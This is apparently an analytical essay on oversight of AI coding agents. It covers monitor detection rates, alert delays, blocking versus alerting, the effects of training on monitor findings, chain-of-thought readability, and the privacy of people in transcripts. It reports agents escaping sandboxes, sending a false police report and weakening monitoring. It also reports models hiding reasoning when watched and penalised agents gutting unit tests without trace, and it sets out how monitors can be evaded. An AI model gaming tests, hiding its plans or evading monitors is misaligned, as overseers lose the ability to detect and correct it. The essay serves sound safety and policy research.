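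There is some reason to suspect that the fall in flags was an illusion. In tests with chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when testers told it that they were monitoring it. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. This evidence doesn't prove that the fall was an illusion, and OpenAI also reported better resistance to manipulation. But it does mean that a detection rate measured on last year's model may be out of date.

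DeepMind has more evidence, but it is no easier to use. In its roadmap, DeepMind treats agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might turn against their employer, and draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Diario TI reports that a prototype reviewed about a million past tasks by coding agents, and that DeepMind used what it learned to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent.

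That finding helps in deciding how to respond to an alert, since an overeager agent may need clearer instructions more than containment. But it covers only the events the monitor flagged. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from a million reviewed tasks without knowing how many of them contained a problem. DeepMind has said that part of its plan is already in use, but not which part, and Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

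### From fifteen minutes to seven months

Delay is easier to measure than detection, at least for the incidents that people eventually find. The known cases vary enormously.

| Incident | Time until detection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model reached the internet during training, September 2026 | 15 minutes | Live monitoring |
| The Hugging Face agents left their closed environment | About 30 minutes, in the replay | OpenAI's later test of its new monitors |
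| A Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic detected it on 28 September |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system, January 2026 | About seven months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |

The comparison does not fairly judge Anthropic's monitors, because Anthropic's two cases come from searches through old records, while OpenAI's come from systems designed to raise an alarm. A later search can still reveal a pattern and let a company notify the people affected, but it comes too late to stop the action. After 72 days, the police will already have dealt with the false report.

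Human review can add as much delay as the software. Diario TI reports that METR's October review of Anthropic noted that people looked at flagged activity days later. At OpenAI, the two agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October did not trigger a page to the security team because neither episode received the highest severity rating. Help Net Security reports that in one episode the monitor kept recording findings that nobody received.

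According to Diario TI, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models have limited abilities, not because of the safeguards. If that is right, the monitoring has not yet been used on the kind of agent it is most needed to catch.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) acknowledge the limits of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

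### What better reporting could show

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes five recommendations for monitoring that reviews agents' work after it is done. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues that outsiders cannot judge how well this monitoring works from what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Four of the recommendations are for figures the companies should report. The example below uses invented numbers, starting from 1,000 attacks, to show what an outsider could do with those figures.

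| What GovAI wants companies to report | Invented figure | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model outputs that the monitor examines, for each type of deployment | 90% | 900 |
| Share of artificial attacks that the system sends to human review | 80% | 720 |
| Share of those that the human reviewers escalate | 90% | 648 |
| Time between an attack and its detection | Half within an hour | 324 within an hour |

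In this example, the company escalates about 65% of attacks and detects about a third in time to stop an attack that takes an hour. If the monitor first flags 95% of the attacks it examines, and later filters discard some of those before anyone reads them, the company could truthfully publish the 95% figure instead. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports the share of attacks that monitors flag, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a person.

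OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The Astra case is a second reason for caution, because OpenAI's researchers noticed something subtle that the monitors did not flag.

The fifth recommendation is that artificial attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might make. This is the hardest recommendation to follow, and two of the other figures depend on it. A company can make its monitor look excellent, even unintentionally, by testing it with clumsy attacks. Nobody has a good collection of real attacks by capable, hostile agents to compare the artificial ones with. Evidence from real use has a related problem. OpenAI warns that its internal traffic reflects how its own researchers work and may not be a guide to other settings.

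Embedded evaluators with access to the records could check some of this. They could verify the coverage figure, follow an artificial attack through every filter and find out whether a person ever read the alert, which outsiders cannot do from published percentages alone. Monika_j and Hobbhahn have argued for embedded evaluations of monitors, and METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of a monitor's performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

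The evaluators may have interests of their own. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads, has run a pilot test of Anthropic's Auto Mode. It is also developing Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to its *From Research to Product*. Building monitors probably makes Apollo a better tester, but it also means Apollo could gain if developers decided that their own monitors were not good enough, so a company or regulator should not rely on Apollo alone.

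The first embedded tests were also limited in scope. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, and they assessed a version of the system that the company was already replacing. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. It also reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR later corrected its notice because one fix was still under way.

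A human tester is also an imperfect substitute for an agent. At Anthropic, a METR researcher took the place of the AI model and defeated some of the monitors with modest effort, but nobody was monitoring his notes and brainstorming. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had monitored them as it monitors a model's reasoning, and concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what he did. That conclusion depends on agents continuing to write down their plans.

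Neither GovAI's figures nor embedded evaluation would reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the testers had not thought to imitate. An average detection rate can also hide a kind of attack that the monitor always misses, and an agent that used only that kind could try repeatedly without raising an alarm. Companies could reveal such gaps by publishing the detection rate for each type of attack and how often their second monitor caught what the first missed.

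## Warning, blocking or training on the monitor's findings

When a monitor notices that a coding agent is about to use a colleague's password, the company can alert a person to decide what to do, or let the monitor block the login. If the agent is still in training, the company can also lower its reward, so that the model becomes less likely to borrow passwords in future jobs. Lowering the reward may be the most thorough remedy because it changes the model itself, but it can also make the monitor worse at detecting misbehavior.

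### Two seconds against fifteen minutes

Suppose the login takes 2 seconds, the monitor's review takes 20 seconds, and a person needs 15 minutes to respond to an alert. Under asynchronous monitoring, the review starts after the login finishes, so the alert goes out at 22 seconds and the person steps in 15 minutes later. By then, an agent that kept acting without a break, at 2 seconds per action, could have taken another 460 actions.

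Under blocking monitoring, the review comes first, so an approved login takes 22 seconds instead of 2, and so does every other action.

| | Alerting | Blocking every action |
|---|---|---|
| Does a detected harmful action take effect? | Yes | No |
| Further actions before a person steps in | Up to 460 | None, if the agent has to wait |
| Time for a harmless job of 300 actions | 10 minutes | 110 minutes |
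| Cost of a false alarm | Staff time | Staff time, and the agent stands idle |

False alarms make blocking slower still. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a job of 300 harmless actions has about a 5% chance of finishing without a false alarm. On average, such a job has three false alarms, which add 45 minutes if a person takes 15 minutes to clear each one.

Automatic pausing is a compromise. It would stop the agent after 22 seconds and ten further actions, but the first login would still have gone through.

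Twenty seconds is also optimistic for asynchronous review. If checks ran 30 minutes apart, the maximum OpenAI plans, an action would wait 15 minutes on average before review began. Some incidents last much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

### Which actions should wait

Blocking makes sense for an action if the harm it prevents is worth more than the delay and the false alarms. As a rough rule, a company should block when:

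*p × d × h > w + f × s*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* the detection rate and *h* the harm that an alert would come too late to prevent. On the other side, *w* is the loss from waiting for the review, *f* the false alarm rate and *s* the loss from a wrong stop.

For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful and the monitor detects 80% of harmful actions. Waiting for the monitor costs 5 cents per action, and it wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions at a cost of $50 each, so blocking costs about 55 cents per action. If a harmful action would destroy a $1 million database that has no backup, blocking prevents an average of $80 of harm per action and is worthwhile. If it would only damage a file that staff could restore for $100, blocking prevents an average of less than a cent. Blocking breaks even when a harmful action would cause about $6,900 of harm.

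Whether staff can undo the action therefore matters more than how suspicious it looks.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Yes | Alert afterwards |
| Restarting a test server | Yes, with some lost time | Alert afterwards |
| Logging in with a colleague's password | Partly, because they can cancel the password but the agent may already have copied data | Block |
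| Sending an email or uploading a file to an outside website | No | Block |
| Deleting data that has no backup | No | Block until a person approves |

A company can also make some irreversible actions reversible. The email system could hold an agent's messages for 20 minutes before sending them, which gives the monitor and a person time to intervene while the agent keeps working. A delete command could move files to a folder that the agent cannot empty. These measures remove much of the conflict between speed and safety, except when the agent needs an immediate reply from outside.

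Reversible actions that each look harmless can together take a long time to undo. If an agent wrongly edits 460 files before a person responds, and each file takes a minute to restore, the repair takes nearly eight hours. Capping the number of actions an agent may take between reviews would limit the damage without delaying each action.

### The cost of live checks

Blocking requires a review of every action it covers, so the amount of compute each review uses matters. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, which check a model's output for violations of the company's policies as the model produces it, originally added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

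For a company that spends $1 million on running a model, that is the difference between $230,000 and $10,000. To reach the lower figure, the expensive analysis can run on no more than about 4% of the traffic if it still costs as much as before, even if the light check is free. Any violation that the light check misses never gets the better analysis.

These figures probably understate the burden of blocking an agent's actions. A reviewer that compares a command with several hours of earlier work must process more text than a classifier that looks for dangerous instructions in an answer. Even a review that uses little computing power holds up the agent if it takes 20 seconds.

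### When a block becomes a penalty

Blocking an agent's attempts to cheat during training may also teach it to avoid the monitor, even if the developer did not intend this. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earns a high reward more common. An attempt to cheat normally earns nothing if the monitor blocks it, but still earns the full reward if the monitor misses it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers deliberately train on a monitor's findings. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the experiment, which led to much of the present concern about the practice.

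The researchers trained a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The agent received a partly finished program and had to make it pass all of its *unit tests*, which are small programs that each check one part of a larger one. The agent alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as viewing and editing files. The honest solution was to write the missing code, but the agent could also get the reward by skipping or changing the tests.

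The monitor was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with a simple instruction to look for cheating. At first the researchers used it only to observe. It caught far more cheating when it read both the agent's chain of thought and its actions than when it read only the actions, because the agent often stated its plan openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". During training, the agent found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the tasks. Cheating rose sharply after each discovery, until the researchers noticed and repaired the faults by hand.

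The researchers then trained an agent, reducing its reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought, and compared it with an agent trained without this penalty. The penalised agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained.

In one example, an agent trained without the penalty wrote that it would add a function to skip every test, and then added it. In another, a penalised agent wrote "Nothing problematic here", considered several possible faults in the program, and then replaced the check inside a test with a command that does nothing.

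Anyone who read this last edit could have seen that the check was gone. The monitor missed it because, in this part of the experiment, the researchers let it read only the chain of thought, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The result shows that a developer who penalises cheating that a monitor finds in the reasoning can make the reasoning useless for detecting it, but not that penalised agents can cheat without leaving any trace. Losing the reasoning as evidence is still serious, because a planted fault in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find if the agent has not written down its plan.

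### How a penalty selects for hidden cheating

The agent does not need to intend any deception for this to happen. Training only has to favour the attempts that the monitor misses.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 attempts at the start of training. In 300 it solves the task honestly, and in 500 it tries honestly and fails. It cheats in the other 200, writing its plan in the reasoning in 190 of them and leaving no sign there in 10. The monitor catches all 190 and none of the 10. Each round of training doubles the relative frequency of every kind of attempt that earns a reward and leaves the rest as they were. After ten rounds, the shares are:

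| What the developer does | Honest successes | Cheating that the monitor flags | Cheating that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reward unchanged | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Gives flagged attempts no reward | 97% | Less than 0.1% | 3% |
| Repairs the tasks so that cheating earns nothing | 99.8% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

The penalty reduces cheating from 40% of attempts to about 3%, but the monitor misses nearly all the remaining cheating, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Deleting the flagged attempts from the training data would have the same result here, because the undetected cheating would still double in every round.

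The developer also can no longer measure how often the agent cheats. With the penalty in place, the monitor flags less than 0.1% of attempts, but it would flag about as few if the agent had learned to cheat far more often without writing its plan down.

### Whether reasoning is still readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued more broadly for caution, describing readable reasoning as a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. Its 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

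Evidence since then is mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the most advanced models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A developer can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing power overall.

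OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave another reason for optimism. A model that cannot easily change how it reasons when told to is also less likely to be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning. In a forum comment, Korbak, who worked on monitoring agents at OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic's Claude models seemed to have become much less able to control their reasoning after the company stopped optimising their chains of thought. This fits the 2025 experiment, but it is only an informal observation. The paper's argument also looks less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions to alter its reasoning far more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

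Developers have also applied the pressure by accident. Training often uses *graders*, language models that read an agent's attempt and score it, and the score affects the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders could read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its own mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

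That is good news, but it does not contradict Baker and colleagues, because a grader that happens to receive the reasoning while scoring a solution applies much weaker pressure than a penalty aimed at the reasoning itself. The accidents still show that a rule against grading the chain of thought is not enough unless someone checks what the graders receive.

Reasoning can also become less readable without any grading. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently redesigned its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but more of their reasoning may now happen where no monitor can read it. Three OpenAI safety researchers had raised concerns about this before the company fired them around the start of October 2026, for reasons that the two sides dispute.

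Readable reasoning seems to have survived so far, but it can't be relied on to last. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, which should at least reveal a sudden decline. Even readable reasoning can persuade a monitor to excuse an action, as apparently happened in the Mythos 5 incident. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are a possible backup because they read the model's activations instead of its words. But penalising an agent for triggering a probe might simply change its activations so that they no longer trigger it.

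### Leaving the reward alone

In 2025, Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong pressure directly to the chain of thought. OpenAI still aims to keep the chain of thought out of the reward in reinforcement learning. Its October 2026 account of its monitoring has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

In its strictest form, such a policy means that the developer leaves a flagged attempt's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in that round's training data. This is uncomfortable because if an agent borrows a password, passes the tests and gets the full reward, the developer is knowingly training it to borrow passwords more often. In the invented example, the developer who leaves the reward unchanged ends up with an agent that cheats in 40% of its attempts.

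The alternative might then seem better, because an agent that cheats 3% of the time may well do less damage than one that cheats 40% of the time, especially if the company has too few staff to follow up every flag. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that future research may show *process supervision* to be the right approach, even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. Process supervision rewards an agent for the steps of its reasoning as well as for the result.

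Whether that is right depends mainly on what is in the hidden 3%. If it is skipped tests, a company could reasonably accept it, since other checks will catch some of them and the rest do limited harm. If it includes attempts to break into other companies' servers, an agent that does this rarely but without warning is worse than one that states its plan every time, provided that someone is ready to stop the agent that states its plan. A developer can't use the monitor to tell which case applies, because after the training it can no longer detect the hidden behavior. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning out of the reward for now, but it doesn't justify letting a known fault grow.

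### Acting on a finding without penalising the reasoning

The best remedy is usually to repair the task. The researchers in the 2025 experiment did this by fixing the two faults their agent had exploited. A repair removes the reward for all cheating of that kind, including cheating the monitor missed, which is why the last row of the table is the best.

It is also slow, and it works only if someone can identify what is wrong. A missing check in a set of tests is easy enough to add. For the borrowed password, engineers could have the scoring program read the database server's log and withhold the reward after any login under another person's account. The score would then depend on what the agent did and not on its reasoning. This might still make the reasoning somewhat less revealing, since the same model produces the reasoning and the actions, but it should be much safer than penalising the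 agent for mentioning the password.

Developers can also make honest behaviour more rewarding. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage the remaining violators to hide their actions more thoroughly. In the model, an agent that cannot complete a task honestly has nothing to lose by cheating if only completion earns a reward and the worst penalty is losing that reward.

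In an example with invented numbers, completing a task earns 1 and cheating succeeds 30% of the time, so cheating is worth 0.3 on average and stopping is worth 0. If the developer gives a credit of 0.4 for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible, stopping becomes better than cheating. The credit must not be too high, because it can also discourage honest attempts. At 0.4, an agent with a 60% chance of solving the task honestly will still try, but one with a 35% chance will give up. Gans and Holden did not test their theoretical result on real agents.

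Another approach is to train on one monitor's findings and keep a second monitor whose findings never affect the reward. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has a separate monitor that looks for reward hacking in training data, and that the company says it does not train its models against this monitor.

A held-back monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody trains against it. For example, two monitors might each detect 80% of cheating attempts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Out of 100 attempts, the first monitor misses 20, and the second, held-back monitor catches only 8 of those. If training removes everything the first monitor detects, the second monitor's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. If the misses were independent, the rate would stay at 80%. The held-back monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as network logs if the first monitor reads the chain of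 thought.

Even at 40%, the second monitor would be useful because it would still be raising alarms after the first had stopped. Staff would then know that training had hidden some of the cheating instead of removing it.

If staff keep adjusting the training until the second monitor also stops raising flags, they are training against that monitor too, only more slowly. The same applies when OpenAI uses misalignment flags to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The pressure is much weaker than when individual attempts are penalized, though. Choosing one of eight training runs passes on at most three bits of information from the monitor, whereas a yes-or-no penalty on 100,000 attempts can pass on up to 100,000 bits. A developer can probably make a few such decisions safely, and should record them so that others can judge how independent the monitor still is.

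According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside group Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will have access to training data, records of interventions in training and flagged behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

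## Whom the monitor protects and whom it controls

A company can monitor its agents to protect people or to control the agents, and it usually does both. Monitoring for protection helps anyone an agent could harm, including its users and outsiders such as the owner of a server it might break into. In a sense, this includes the agent itself, if a stranger has hijacked it by planting instructions in something it reads. When monitoring is used for control, it helps whoever sets the agent's rules.

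The alert about the borrowed password both protects people and helps the company control them. It protects the password's owner, who might otherwise be blamed for anything the agent did under his name, and the customers whose details are in the database. It also helps the company enforce its rule against using other people's accounts, which the company would want to do even if this login were harmless. The company also learns from the alert what the engineer asked for that evening and that her colleague left a password in a shared folder. Security staff could use this information to clean up the folder, and a manager could use it to discipline the engineer or her colleague.

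The two purposes conflict when the danger comes from whoever sets the rules. Suppose an executive tells an agent to delete emails that a court has asked for, and the agent refuses. A monitor told to look for disobedience would report the refusal, while one told to look for harm to others would report the order, even if both ran on the same software and read the same transcript.

### Care and control

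The word "surveillance" comes from the French for "to watch over", which both nurses and prison guards do. *Fear, Surveillance, and Consumption* (Lyon, 2003) describes how surveillance both protects and controls people. When the sociologist David Lyon wrote the article, two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance suggested suspicion and secrecy, but also airport checks and preventing danger. He treats social control as one consequence of surveillance.

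Lyon has also argued that a caring form of surveillance is possible and desirable. In *Performance, Transparency, and the Cultures of Surveillance*, James Harding questioned whether this view ends up excusing abusive surveillance by suggesting that it should be reformed rather than abolished. According to the encyclopedia article *David Lyon (sociologist)*, Lyon replied that people should eradicate abusive practices, but that this does not rule out a surveillance of care.

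Harding's worry applies to AI monitoring because a company can describe almost any monitoring as a safety measure. Even a sincere company may keep records that a later manager uses against the staff. The company's design choices are therefore better evidence of whom the monitor protects and whom it controls than its stated aims are.

| Choice | Closer to protection | Closer to control |
|---|---|---|
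| What the company records | Actions that could harm someone, with enough context to judge them | Everything the agent and its user write |
| Who may read the records | Staff who are handling an alert, and the people it affects | Anyone whom the company's leaders choose |
| How long the company keeps them | Until a date that it sets in advance | Indefinitely |
| What readers may use them for | Finding and repairing harm | Any purpose, including judging staff |
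| Whether people can appeal | They can see the evidence and dispute it | The decision is final |

Moving towards protection has drawbacks in some rows. A monitor with less context will miss more, and an investigator may need a record that the company has already deleted. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's draft guidelines for training recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts, such as in accounts where data can be written only once. This makes sense for training runs, which contain little about any particular person. If a company stored its engineers' everyday work this way, nobody could remove a private message that one of them had pasted in by mistake. One compromise is to delete the text after a fixed period and keep only its fingerprint, so investigators can still check whether a surviving copy is genuine.

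The limit on use is probably the most important of the five, because records kept for one purpose tend to be used for others. Lyon (2010) describes how surveillance systems that were once separate, such as those for employment, health, insurance and credit, increasingly converge. Agents' transcripts would fit easily into such a system because they record ordinary work in great detail. A company that searches them for break-ins could start searching them for slow employees without collecting anything new. Software can make this harder by requiring the reader to enter the number of an open alert before opening a transcript.

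### What monitoring does to people at work

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring of employees for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 73 groups totaling 17,512 people. One analysis compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and another compared different ways of monitoring.

Monitored people reported more stress, with a correlation of 0.19. If half of a large group is monitored and stress follows a bell curve in both halves, this means a randomly chosen monitored person has about a 61% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. The correlation between monitoring and doing assigned tasks well was 0.11, which corresponds to a chance of about 56%. When Ravid and colleagues also counted learning and helpful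 behaviour outside those tasks, the correlation fell to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

They then grouped the studies by the reason employers gave for monitoring. An asterisk marks correlations statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Stated purpose | Performance | Attitudes to work | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | 0.05 | −0.20* | 0.15* |
| Training and development | Too few studies | 0.20 | No studies |
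| Administration and safety | 0.16* | 0.05* | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.19* |

Monitoring for administration and safety looks best for employee performance, while monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with better performance. Employees also had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* adds that monitoring tends to harm job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish.

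Stress depends less on the purpose of the monitoring. Ravid and colleagues conclude that it rises with every kind of monitoring they could examine, although their result for administration and safety comes from only four groups and could be due to chance. Results also varied widely across studies, and the later journal version has different figures, so the small performance gains in particular call for caution.

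These findings are poor evidence about how an agent will respond to monitoring. Employees worry about their jobs and resent a loss of privacy, and nobody has shown that an agent does either. An agent may learn to hide misbehaviour if developers penalise what a monitor flags, but this does not require resentment. The findings are much better evidence about the people who work with agents.

### The person in the transcript

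If a company monitors everything a coding agent does, it also monitors the engineer who works through that agent six hours a day. The transcript contains her questions, her mistakes and her irritation, along with anything the agent opened for her, perhaps including her email.

Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring by how invasive its target is. Tracking a person's thoughts, feelings, bodily signals or the content of their personal emails is the most invasive, followed by tracking their location and then measuring how well they do a task. The transcript is the most informative record for the monitor, but by this ranking it is also potentially the most invasive one for the engineer. A database server's log of a login reveals far less about her.

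Some methods deliberately analyze users' reactions. OpenAI describes one on its alignment blog, in which reasoning models look for a model's mistakes by studying how people respond to it. Users' replies often show when a model has failed to help, and OpenAI reports that its models can pick up subtle signs of this even when the user has not noticed anything wrong. This protects users directly, because it can find failures that nobody would have reported. But in an office, the same analysis could show a manager which employees are confused or fed up. A company could avoid this by keeping only the findings about the model.

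The engineer may accept monitoring that she understands as a safety measure. If her manager then quotes the transcripts in her annual review, the company has moved from the third row of the table above to the first, where attitudes were clearly worse. Engineers who expect this may also give agents vaguer requests or use tools that the company does not monitor, and the company's monitoring coverage would fall.

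### When the agent works for a customer

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for outside customers to fit technical limits and privacy requirements. The customer version differs from OpenAI's internal system mainly in who learns of a problem.

| | OpenAI's internal system | Outside customers' use of its most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an alert | OpenAI's own responders | The user, and the customer's security team if it has set up alerts |
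| Do flagged cases routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers? | Yes, if the automated investigation calls for it | No |
| What the monitor can use | The agent's history and, for sensitive work, network logs and other telemetry | Possibly much less, if OpenAI has promised to keep no data |
| Automatic response | A pause after some critical alerts | A pause where the system supports it |

Under its Zero Data Retention promise, OpenAI does not keep eligible customers' requests or answers after processing them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). OpenAI can still screen each request as it arrives, but it has no history to compare the request with.

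In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to recover part of that history, called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the content on its own systems or, in a planned alternative, on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a signal identifying the type of activity, but OpenAI's staff cannot read the content. Like the monitoring in the table, the system has to work without staff reading everything, but it is meant to catch misuse by customers rather than misbehaviour by the agent.

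The gain in privacy is considerable. A hospital's agent may read thousands of patients' records. Because OpenAI's employees cannot open these records, they cannot leak them, sell them or read them out of curiosity, and a later manager cannot find a new use for them.

Some of the lost context is also easy to replace. If the complaint agent copies three customers' records for each complaint, a counter on the customer's own system would pass the limit of 200 at the 67th complaint, and the signal to OpenAI would need to contain only the words "bulk copying". But OpenAI can't tell from such a short signal whether someone is stealing the records or the company is moving them to a new database.

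The loss of human review does the most harm here. Suppose OpenAI receives 1,000 signals of attempted password theft, of which 50 are real and the rest come from security firms testing their clients' systems. A reviewer with the transcripts could classify most of them correctly. With the signals alone, OpenAI would have to restrict 950 honest customers, let 50 thieves carry on, or ask all 1,000 to explain themselves.

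OpenAI lets customers appeal an alert by investigating it in their own records and choosing to share details that show the activity was legitimate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company has given few details of how it will handle false positives. An honest customer who appeals this way gives up some privacy to clear its name, so a high false alarm rate would defeat part of the system's purpose.

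Whether the customer is the right person to alert depends on who is in danger. If an agent is about to delete the customer's own files, the customer has good reason to stop it. But if the customer told the agent to break into someone else's server, the alert goes to the person responsible, which is as useless as having a monitored agent deliver its own report. Even an innocent customer may prefer not to tell an outsider that its agent has been in their network. It is probably best to alert the customer in every case and also send OpenAI a limited signal when the possible victim is an outsider.

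### Strict control of agents whose values nobody can verify

Nobody can yet inspect a model directly to check what it values. Developers have to infer this from its behaviour, and tests are an imperfect guide. For this reason, OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their closed environments to test whether the barriers hold.

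The argument for strict control is that trusting an untrustworthy agent can do more harm than watching a trustworthy one too closely. Excessive monitoring wastes computing power and some staff time, but the company can relax it later. An untrustworthy agent that is left unchecked may break into other companies, and a break-in can't be undone. This argument is convincing when applied to the agent's actions.

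Monitoring that is meant to be relaxed later may be permanent if relaxing it requires proof that the agents are safe. Suppose a company would relax its monitoring once it was 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million contained a serious incident. It would need about three million runs without such an incident, all examined by a monitor that missed nothing. A company whose agents complete 3,000 jobs a night would take 1,000 nights to reach that number, and it would have replaced the model long before then.

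A company can reply that it needs less proof for low-stakes jobs and could relax monitoring of them early. OpenAI already expects alignment and system-level controls to become more important as a model gains wider access. But there is no public statement of the evidence that would justify less monitoring.

Doubt about the agent also doesn't justify everything monitoring makes possible. When the company needs to know whether the agent exceeded the engineer's request, it has a reason to read the request, but that doesn't give it a reason to judge how clever she is from it.

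### A monitor that answers to a small group

Large organisations have always needed many people to carry out orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An executive who wanted to destroy evidence used to need a willing clerk. If agents do the clerk's work, and a monitor reports every refusal as a fault to be corrected, the executive needs the cooperation of only the few people who control the monitor. Those people gain power as the number of agents grows. A developer that monitored thousands of customers' agents and alone decided what counted as misconduct would be setting rules for much of the economy.

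The people at the top of a direct reporting line can abuse it even when the monitor is independent of the agent's own team, and the better the line works, the more they can do with it.

One argument for the monitor is that it records orders as well as actions. The transcript of the agent that refused to delete the emails also contains the executive's instruction. Without monitoring, the executive could give the same order and leave less evidence. So the danger comes less from having a monitor than from letting a small group alone control its rules and records. The usual safeguards are to send reports to more than one recipient, to publish the monitor's rules or show them to an auditor, and to check on the people who read the records.

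Sending alerts to more recipients increases the risk to privacy. Suppose each recipient independently has a 30% chance of burying an embarrassing alert and a 2% chance of leaking the records that come with it. Going from one recipient to three cuts the chance that the alert stays buried from 30% to 2.7%, but raises the chance of a leak from 2% to nearly 6%. A company can get most of the benefit by sending all three a short notice of the alert and giving the full transcript only to the one who investigates. The recipients must also be independent of each other, and three directors appointed by the same chief executive may not be.

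ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, and can get access to monitoring systems and source code where their work requires it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

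These assessments should show whether the monitors work, but none of the assignments that ITPro describes covers who inside OpenAI reads the records, or why. Checking that would take a different and fairly cheap kind of audit. The system would log each time someone opens a transcript, and software would try to match it to an alert. If staff opened 2,000 transcripts in a quarter and the software matched 1,960, the auditor would ask about the other 40. This would deter casual snooping, but it would not catch someone who opened a transcript for a good reason and then misused it.

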